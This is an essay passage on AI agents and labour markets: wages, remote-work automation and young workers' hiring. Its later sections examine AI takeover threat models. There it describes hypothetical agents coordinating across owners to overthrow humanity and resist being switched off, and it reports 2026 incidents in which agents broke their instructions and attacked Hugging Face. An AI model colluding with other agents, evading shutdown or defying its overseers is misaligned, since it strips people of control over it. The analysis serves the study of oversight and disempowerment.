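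Suppose an AI agent running on a chip can produce, in an hour, either $1,000 worth of drug research or as much bookkeeping as a person does in ten hours. Using the chip for bookkeeping means giving up $1,000 of research, or $100 for each hour of human work it replaces. A human bookkeeper who charges $40 an hour is cheaper, despite being ten times slower. But if chips become so plentiful that the best other use of an hour is worth only $20, the agent's bookkeeping costs $2 for each hour of human work, and the bookkeeper can't charge more than that.

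Smith's argument therefore depends on chips remaining scarce relative to the valuable things they could do. They are scarce now, but their supply is growing fast. Smith accepts that people could be in trouble if AI competed with them for a resource they need, such as energy.

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (January 2025), Matthew Barnett rejects the argument that comparative advantage will protect human wages. He points out that comparative advantage shows people would gain by trading with AI instead of producing everything for themselves, but not that the trade would pay enough to live on. Anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage. Barnett's logic is correct, so Smith's conclusion depends on chips staying scarce. Their disagreement is about how much computation will be available.

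### Wages below the cost of food

Barnett estimates a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive, within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He assumes AI that can replace people in all work, including physical work, which is much more than a human-level agent at a computer could do.

Barnett's short-term argument resembles the first model above. Manufacturers can make AI hardware faster than anyone can build railways, so labour could outgrow the capital it needs. But he thinks this effect may be weaker than it looks, because AI workers would also build equipment and invent better technology. He finds it plausible that wages would rise for many years after such AI arrives.

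Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run because investment can't increase some resources, such as land. Suppose labour, capital and land have exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the output formula. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold and land doesn't, wages fall by 37%. Technology would have to raise productivity by 58% to make up for this, which seems achievable for an economy with a hundred times as many workers. But technology can't improve forever. He calculates that growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, the scarcity of land will start to lower wages.

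For most of history, starvation set a floor under wages. When wages fell too low, people died or had fewer children, and the smaller workforce could then earn more. AI workers would remove this floor because they can keep multiplying as long as they earn enough to pay for their electricity, which may cost less than feeding a person.

Barnett calls his percentages guesses, and the estimate for 100 years depends on when technology approaches limits that he says are still far away. He adds that wages might hold up if governments protect human workers from competition, or if customers prefer a human nurse or musician even when a machine is just as good. The estimate is best read as a reason to doubt that wages must always rise with automation.

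Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation would probably make most people much better off, because people also receive income from investments. It was published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate labour. Investment income would not help people who have only their wages, unless a government gave them a share. Epoch AI has classified proposals for this kind of redistribution, which are easier to carry out while workers still have some bargaining power.

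### Automating everything that can be done from home

Most current AI agents work only through a computer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated what would happen if AI automated all remote work, meaning anything a person could do from home with a computer and an internet connection. It used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that 34% could be done remotely.

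The important parameter is the elasticity of substitution, here between remote and in-person work. If it is below 1, extra remote work quickly loses its value because there isn't enough in-person work to go with it. If it is above 1, the economy can rearrange itself to use more of whatever is plentiful. The formula is:

output = technology × [0.34 × remote^ρ + 0.66 × in-person^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

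For its cautious case, Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.5, taken from studies of how readily people substitute between food and other goods. With this value, the American economy roughly doubles in size when the amount of remote work grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With an elasticity of 10, it grows more than tenfold. Over ten years, these increases amount to annual growth of about 7% and more than 25%, respectively.

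Even the cautious result depends on people changing jobs. Epoch AI assumed that half of the displaced remote workers would move to in-person work. If none of them did, the formula would limit the increase to about 50%, however many agents there were, because in-person work would be the bottleneck. The same formula implies that pay for in-person work, such as electrical work, would more than double in the cautious case, while pay for remote work, such as accounting, would fall almost to nothing, which would give remote workers good reason to retrain.

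The evidence for a high elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work is mixed. Epoch AI points out that American output fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers moved to working from home. But many of them were doing the same tasks in a different place, which doesn't show that the economy can do without in-person tasks. The 682 estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers mostly range from 1 to 3, and a review that corrected for selective publication suggested about 4. Remote and in-person work may be less interchangeable than skilled and unskilled workers, because many jobs mix remote and in-person tasks. All five main tasks can be done remotely in only 13% of occupations.

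The assumed 100- to 1,000-fold increase in remote work would take tens of billions of digital workers, thousands of times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme scenario in which American output is 32% higher in 2030 because of AI. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is higher. These changes are in the same direction as those in Epoch AI's cautious case, but much smaller.

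### Miami in 1980

Economists have usually studied sudden increases in the number of workers by looking at immigration. In 1980, Fidel Castro allowed Cubans to leave from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 left within a few months, and enough of them settled in Miami to raise its labour force by about 7%. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, wages would fall by about 2% if the city's capital stayed fixed.

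David Card compared Miami with four similar American cities in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990). He found that the boatlift had virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers, including Cubans who had arrived earlier. Many economists took this as evidence that a city can absorb many newcomers quickly.

George Borjas challenged this conclusion in 2017. Most of the new arrivals had not finished high school, so he looked at the men they were most likely to compete with, non-Hispanic high school dropouts aged 25 to 59. Their wages fell by 10% to 30%. But the survey he used included at most a few dozen such men in Miami each year. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt later pointed out that the proportion of Black men in this group had risen sharply at about the same time, partly because the survey had begun to cover them better. Black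 men in Miami earned less on average, so that change alone could explain much of the fall, though Borjas disputes this.

The dispute is about a small group of workers, and few economists think the boatlift did much harm to Miami's average worker. For AI, the more interesting question is whether the things that helped Miami would be available again.

The new Miamians spent their wages on rent, food and haircuts, which created work for other people in the same city. An AI agent earns money for its deployer, who may spend it on chips and electricity or pay it to shareholders. That spending also employs people, but often in other places and trades. It helps electricians who wire data centres, for example, but does little for a translator in Miami. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking doubled to 1.4% of American output by early 2026.

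Miami was also only one city, and some people who might have moved there went elsewhere, which relieved the pressure on its labour market. Deployers can start agents for employers in every city on the same day, so workers may have no unaffected city to move to. They would have to change occupations instead, which usually takes longer than moving house because it involves retraining.

The newcomers' limited English steered many of them towards manual jobs and left locals with an advantage in jobs that needed the language. Agents write fluent English from the first day but can't do physical work, so they would put more pressure on office workers than on manual workers, at least until robots improve.

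A 7% increase in the world's workforce would be about 250 million worker-equivalents, which is within Epoch AI's 2025 range for one company. The boatlift probably shows that a single increase of this size need not be a disaster, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the same increase came every few months.

### What has happened so far

American firms have adopted AI quickly, but most still don't report using it. In September 2023, 3.7% told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. By July 2026 the figure was 22%, although the bureau had since broadened its question. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

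The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear link so far between AI and overall employment. Some groups have seen larger changes. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one freelance website had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

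The labour-supply model would predict roughly this pattern for a workforce of a few million agents with a narrow range of skills. The pattern barely tests the model, though, because a predicted fall of 0.06% in average wages would be too small to detect in any data.

The most detailed evidence of harm concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

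Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. The most exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had grown as fast as the least exposed groups, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

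Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Employers seem to have kept starting salaries the same and offered fewer jobs, whereas in the simple model wages fall until everyone finds work.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also compared occupations by how people use AI in them, based on records of requests to Anthropic's Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do a task for them, but was flat or rising where they mostly used it to learn or to improve their own work. This is the strongest sign in the data that AI is involved, because other explanations would not obviously account for the difference.

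### AI or working from home?

The jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, and working from home also became common shortly before young people's prospects worsened. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that earlier studies confused the effects of AI with those of working from home. It uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

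Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure alone predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in highly exposed occupations, relative to much less exposed ones. Remote work alone predicted about the same fall. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared. They estimate that by 2025, about 1 in 20 new financial analyst hires had shifted from a junior to a senior person, relative to carpenter hires.

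They have a plausible explanation for why remote work would do this. A new employee takes up a senior colleague's time and learns partly by sitting near people who know the job. When everyone works from home, supervision takes longer and learning is slower, so hiring a beginner becomes a worse investment.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure. The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with various factors held constant.

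| Factor held constant | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Working from home accounts for little of the gap here, and education for half of it or more. With all three factors held constant, chance could explain what remains. It is hard to say whether the education adjustment is fair. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge they learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports AI as a cause. But they also found a larger gap at ADP's customers than in national surveys,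 and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

The two teams may disagree partly because one counted young people in work up to mid-2026, while the other measured the junior share of new hires up to 2025. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are closely correlated across occupations (rank correlation 0.77), so small differences in data or method can change which one appears responsible.

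The timing of the fall in junior hiring gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether AI caused it. Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released, which suggests another cause. A study by Joshua Mask, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026), found no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening through June 2026, years after the move to remote work and while AI was improving fast.

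If AI were putting many graduates out of work, unemployment should have risen in the summer of 2026, when a new class left university and far more firms were using AI than before. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with a monthly government survey of households. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July or August compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. They also found no significant increase when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, which made the rate nearly two percentage points higher. Average summer rates since 2022 were between 6.3% and 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

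Their result and the 19% gap can both be true. A graduate who can't find a job in software may take one in a shop or a hospital, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. The graduate might still earn less or not use their degree, and the unemployment rate would not capture either. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll database and could miss a modest effect.

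Whichever cause matters more, fewer beginners now means fewer experienced workers later. A firm that hires no junior accountants in 2026 will have no home-grown accountants with ten years' experience in 2036. By then, agents may be able to do the senior work too. If they can't, the firm will have to compete for the few people other firms trained.

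## Could numbers alone shift control away from humans?

People who lose work to AI agents may also lose influence, because employers and governments give most attention to those they depend on. Some writers fear a much larger loss, in which humans no longer decide what happens to them. Karnofsky has argued that a large enough population of agents could take control by force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no agent ever disobeyed.

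### Takeover by numbers

Karnofsky made his case in 2022, in the same Cold Takes post as his estimate of several hundred million copies. As in his later interview with Wiblin, he did not rely on superintelligence. His argument has five steps:

1. A developer builds an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do from a computer, but no more than that. (Assumed.)
2. The developer can run several hundred million copies for a year, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves. (Argued, from estimates of computation.)
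3. The copies earn money to buy more chips and find ways to run on less computation, until they rival humans in number and resources. (Argued, in outline.)
4. The copies want to overthrow humanity, and they coordinate to do it, even across different owners. (Assumed.)
5. A group with human skills and comparable numbers and resources could defeat humanity. (Argued, partly by analogy.)

Karnofsky explicitly assumes hostility. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing AI systems that try to overthrow them, and leaves the reason for later posts. He thinks it is alarming enough that such systems could end civilisation if they tried, because very few things on Earth could.

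An army could depose almost any government if all its soldiers agreed to, but most governments keep one anyway, because soldiers seldom all agree. Governments still have good reason to care what their soldiers want and whether they can plot together. Anyone who runs a large fleet of AI agents has the same reason to care about the agents. However, Karnofsky's argument doesn't show how likely the agents are to revolt.

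He compares the last step to a planet of highly skilled people, about as numerous as we are and multiplying fast, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry about them. However, he gives his AIs the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and traders. A billion agents with the abilities of ordinary working adults would be less dangerous. The AI workforce is also far smaller than his scenario requires. The estimate for 2026 is at most 60 million worker-equivalents, which is under 1% of the human population.

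### Off switches, rival owners and warnings

Agents run on servers, and people can switch servers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. He still expects that a large population of agents could find some way to protect itself, especially if the agents people turned to for help sided with the other agents.

Many companies and governments will have their own agents, which might stop any one group from dominating. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new military technology. He thinks it fails if the agents share goals that differ from ours and cooperate regardless of who owns them, because the outcome would then depend on "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans".

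He also expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points out that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face joined in with similar speed, though that incident also served as a warning. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since called for slower development.

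All three of Karnofsky's answers rely on his assumption that agents coordinate. If agents with different owners don't cooperate, a company that loses control of its fleet can ask for help from other owners' fleets. Rival fleets would also limit one another's power, and a revolt by one would alert the owners of the others.

### Would anyone deploy so many copies?

Critics of the 2036 scenario doubt that a developer could use several hundred million copies so soon. A manager at a trading firm who received a million new staff tomorrow would have to write their job descriptions, divide up the work and decide who checks whom. Research also takes time to become a product, because somebody has to build a prototype, test it, get a regulator's approval and find customers, and much of this happens outside a computer.

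Cost is another reason for doubt. At 2021 prices of about $1 for 10^17 FLOP, the 10^30 FLOP that Karnofsky assumed for training would cost $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's yearly output. Prices have been falling, but a project close to that size would probably need government backing. That government might be only a year or two ahead of its rivals, and might prefer to use that time for surveillance, mining or weapons instead of running hundreds of millions of AI researchers.

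These doubts are weaker than they first appear, because managers will have had years of practice with less capable agents, research is fairly easy to divide up, and some agents can supervise others. Anthropic already runs about 30,000 agents at a time on research and engineering.

Someone who rejects the figure of several hundred million agents can still find a takeover plausible. If agents did coordinate, a few million in important positions might be more dangerous than several hundred million writing market research. The number of agents would then be a poor measure of the danger, and knowing what deployers had put them in charge of would be more useful.

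Agents also depend on people to survive. People mine copper, run power stations and replace broken chips, and agents without bodies can't do this work. If agents defeated humanity before there were enough capable robots, they would cut off their own supplies. This protection is temporary, since robots are improving and existing chips would last for years.

### Why would copies trust one another?

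Agents whose goals conflict with ours might also have goals that conflict with each other's. People with incompatible aims still form alliances when they expect to share the gains, so disagreement among agents would not rule out a revolt. But a revolt would require agents to trust one another, and that may be harder than Karnofsky's assumption implies.

An agent at a bank that wanted to plot with an agent at a shipping company would have to find that agent, reveal its intentions and judge whether the reply was genuine. The bank's security staff could pose as a willing conspirator to learn the plan. If engineers invented a reliable way for agents to check one another's intentions, the bank could use it to check its own agents too. Anything that makes plotting easier would therefore tend to make oversight easier. Companies have a reason to pay for that oversight because they want their agents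 to do what the company wants, and other AI systems could do much of the work.

This argument is most convincing for different models with different owners. Copies of one model may need little discussion to cooperate, because they are likely to react to the same opportunity in the same way. Companies under pressure to release a product may also neglect oversight, even if it would help them later. OpenAI failed to keep its test agents apart, although it had strong reasons to do so. But those agents all belonged to one company, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what agents at a bank and a shipping company would do.

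### Keeping bad actors outnumbered

In his 2023 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky hoped that safe agents could keep dangerous ones in check, as law-abiding people do with criminals. This is compatible with his 2022 takeover argument, because a larger population strengthens whichever side has the majority. There he assumed that all the agents were united against humans, while in the hopeful case most of them side with humans.

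For this to work, most agents must be safe and stay safe. The proportion of criminals in a human population changes slowly because millions of people make separate choices, but a billion agents might run on only a handful of models. Suppose each model has an independent 10% chance of being dangerous in all its copies. If every agent runs on one model, there is a 10% chance that they are all dangerous. If three models have equal shares, the chance that dangerous agents form a majority is 2.8%, and with nine models it is below 0.1%. In practice, models share many of their errors, so adding more models would help less than in this calculation.

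Someone also has to put the safe agents to work on defence. Most law-abiding people never arrest anyone, but they pay for the police, report crimes and refuse to help criminals. A deployer earns nothing when its agents report another company's agents, so governments might have to pay for this or require it. The safe agents would also need about as much computing power as the unsafe ones, since a small group with most of the chips could do more work than a larger group.

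Even a large majority offers little protection against an act that one agent can commit and a million others can't undo.

### Losing influence without a revolt

If companies do keep their agents obedient, the agents will do what companies and governments want. Kulveit and colleagues ask why those organisations would go on wanting what is good for people. Humans influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the researchers argue that firms' and states' need for human labour and cooperation is probably a more important source of influence, and one that is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

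They use coffee as an example. You can buy a cup because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and you can pay for it because somebody wants your work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output, and workers have received around 60% of output for over a century. People therefore do most of the producing and buying.

If agents replace most workers and nobody redistributes the income, households will have less to spend. Firms will then earn more by serving other customers, such as companies that want chips, electricity and data centres. Each firm would still give its customers what they asked for, but ordinary people would make up a smaller share of those customers.

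Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even get richer, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

One difficulty with this account is that an agent's earnings normally belong to its deployer. As long as they do, humans still direct the economy, though they may be only a few thousand shareholders. That would be a familiar problem of inequality, which governments already have tools to address, such as taxes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power might concentrate in this way, but they expect owners to hand decisions to AI, including what to invest in and whom to buy from. An owner who approves every recommendation has the legal right to decide but very little practical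 control.

### States that need fewer people

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical argument that this dependence gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Needing people also limits what rulers can do, because soldiers and police come from the population and may refuse to fire on it, and officials can quietly decline to enforce a cruel rule.

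Copying could remove much of this dependence. A government needs many officials because each can handle only so many files. If it can run another 10,000 copies of a competent AI clerk, it no longer has to recruit 10,000 people who might object to their orders. Agents of ordinary ability would be enough if they were cheap and obedient. Citizens would then lose the protection of having officials who might refuse, even though obedience is usually reassuring in a machine.

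The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. Norway is one exception. It became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democracy was already strong. This suggests that countries with good institutions could keep them for a long time after agents take over much of the work. The comparison is limited, though, because Norway still needs its citizens to run its ministries and army, and agents could take over those jobs too.

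The problem also complicates the usual remedy for lost wages, which is to tax the owners of agents and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as moving the burden from the economy to politics, where people rely more on a government that has less reason to serve them.

### The pressure to delegate

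Aguirre argues that competition pushes people to delegate to AI even if they notice control shifting, since those who make decisions themselves fall behind those who let AI decide. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of companies and countries. A country that keeps humans in charge of its defence planning may fear a rival that does not. AI companies can also use their profits to lobby governments and influence public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have restrained them.

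There is already some evidence of this pressure. The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output partly by letting many more code changes through without human review. In *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue that competition is pushing AI into use faster than people can control it. They cite the Hugging Face incident and their own work in education.

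Delegation may also be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which would make AI more necessary when it arrives. This shift has already begun if AI is part of why firms are hiring fewer beginners.

### Slow adoption and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent actors. They expect AI's main effects to unfold over decades. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

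In their argument about speed, they separate three stages, which the law review site Jotwell illustrates with legal work. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the adoption of that tool by large numbers of law firms is diffusion. Diffusion tends to be slow because firms have to change how they work. A developer might be able to start a million copies of a model in an afternoon, but they don't replace any lawyers if no law firm has found a use for them.

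*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people and organisations will remain in charge and spend more and more of their working time controlling AI, according to a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026). If this is right, the gradual loss of human influence would stall, because firms would still need human workers as supervisors, and those workers would earn wages and could refuse orders.

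It is uncertain whether supervision can employ that many people. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, interprets Narayanan as accepting that AI could take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. When machines replaced physical labor, people moved to mental work, and the post raises the question of what work they would move to next. A supervisor who has to approve a thousand decisions an hour has only nominal control, because there is too little time to evaluate each one.

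Jedlička (2026) raises a different, sociological objection to gradual disempowerment in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas people have often organised against changes they disliked. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. But they don't show that this would always happen, and a strike or a new law binds competitors too.

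Jedlička instead expects conflict over AI to make its future less predictable, with sudden reversals and perhaps serious upheaval before the most advanced systems arrive. Another forum post, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions whether institutions work well enough today to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, people may have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and may be less able to defend it.

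### After the incidents of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in September 2026 in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They write that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and they agree with security specialists that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies are run.

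They also concede that controlling agents is still an unsolved problem. They think people will be able to control more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in research, practical tools and changes inside organisations, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that this is possible. Their position is more conditional than it was in 2025, but they still think the problem lies mainly with companies, and that companies can be made to behave better.

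The incidents are weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, because the agents at OpenAI broke their instructions and Kulveit and colleagues are worried about agents that follow instructions. A company could adopt every safeguard that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend and still replace most of its staff with agents, and its customers might be happy with the result.

### Who could reduce the number?

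Karnofsky and his critics disagree mainly about whether copies would coordinate. The takeover argument requires cooperation between agents with different owners and different models, so more incidents inside a single company won't settle the disagreement. Researchers could test for such cooperation by giving these agents a shared opportunity to cheat and an overseer who sometimes poses as one of them. If the agents regularly cooperated despite the risk of being caught, rival fleets of agents would offer much less protection than critics hope.

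Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether people will keep the power to reduce the number of agents. That power requires a working off switch, someone with the authority to use it, and a society that can bear the consequences. Karnofsky fears that the switch will stop working, whereas in gradual disempowerment it may work perfectly but nobody can bear the consequences of using it.

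Shutting agents down is easy when nobody depends on them. OpenAI could deactivate the model behind the Hugging Face attack with little disruption because the model had no customers. A hospital that uses agents for a tenth of its administration could also manage without them for a week. But if agents do nine tenths of the work and the staff who used to do it have left, switching the agents off might stop everyone's pay and make patients miss their operations. The hospital's manager would still have full authority over the agents but would hardly ever dare to use it.

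Some of this dependence is measurable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, but people could at least use these figures to tell whether they were losing control. Organisations could also switch off some of their AI agents for a day and see what work stops.
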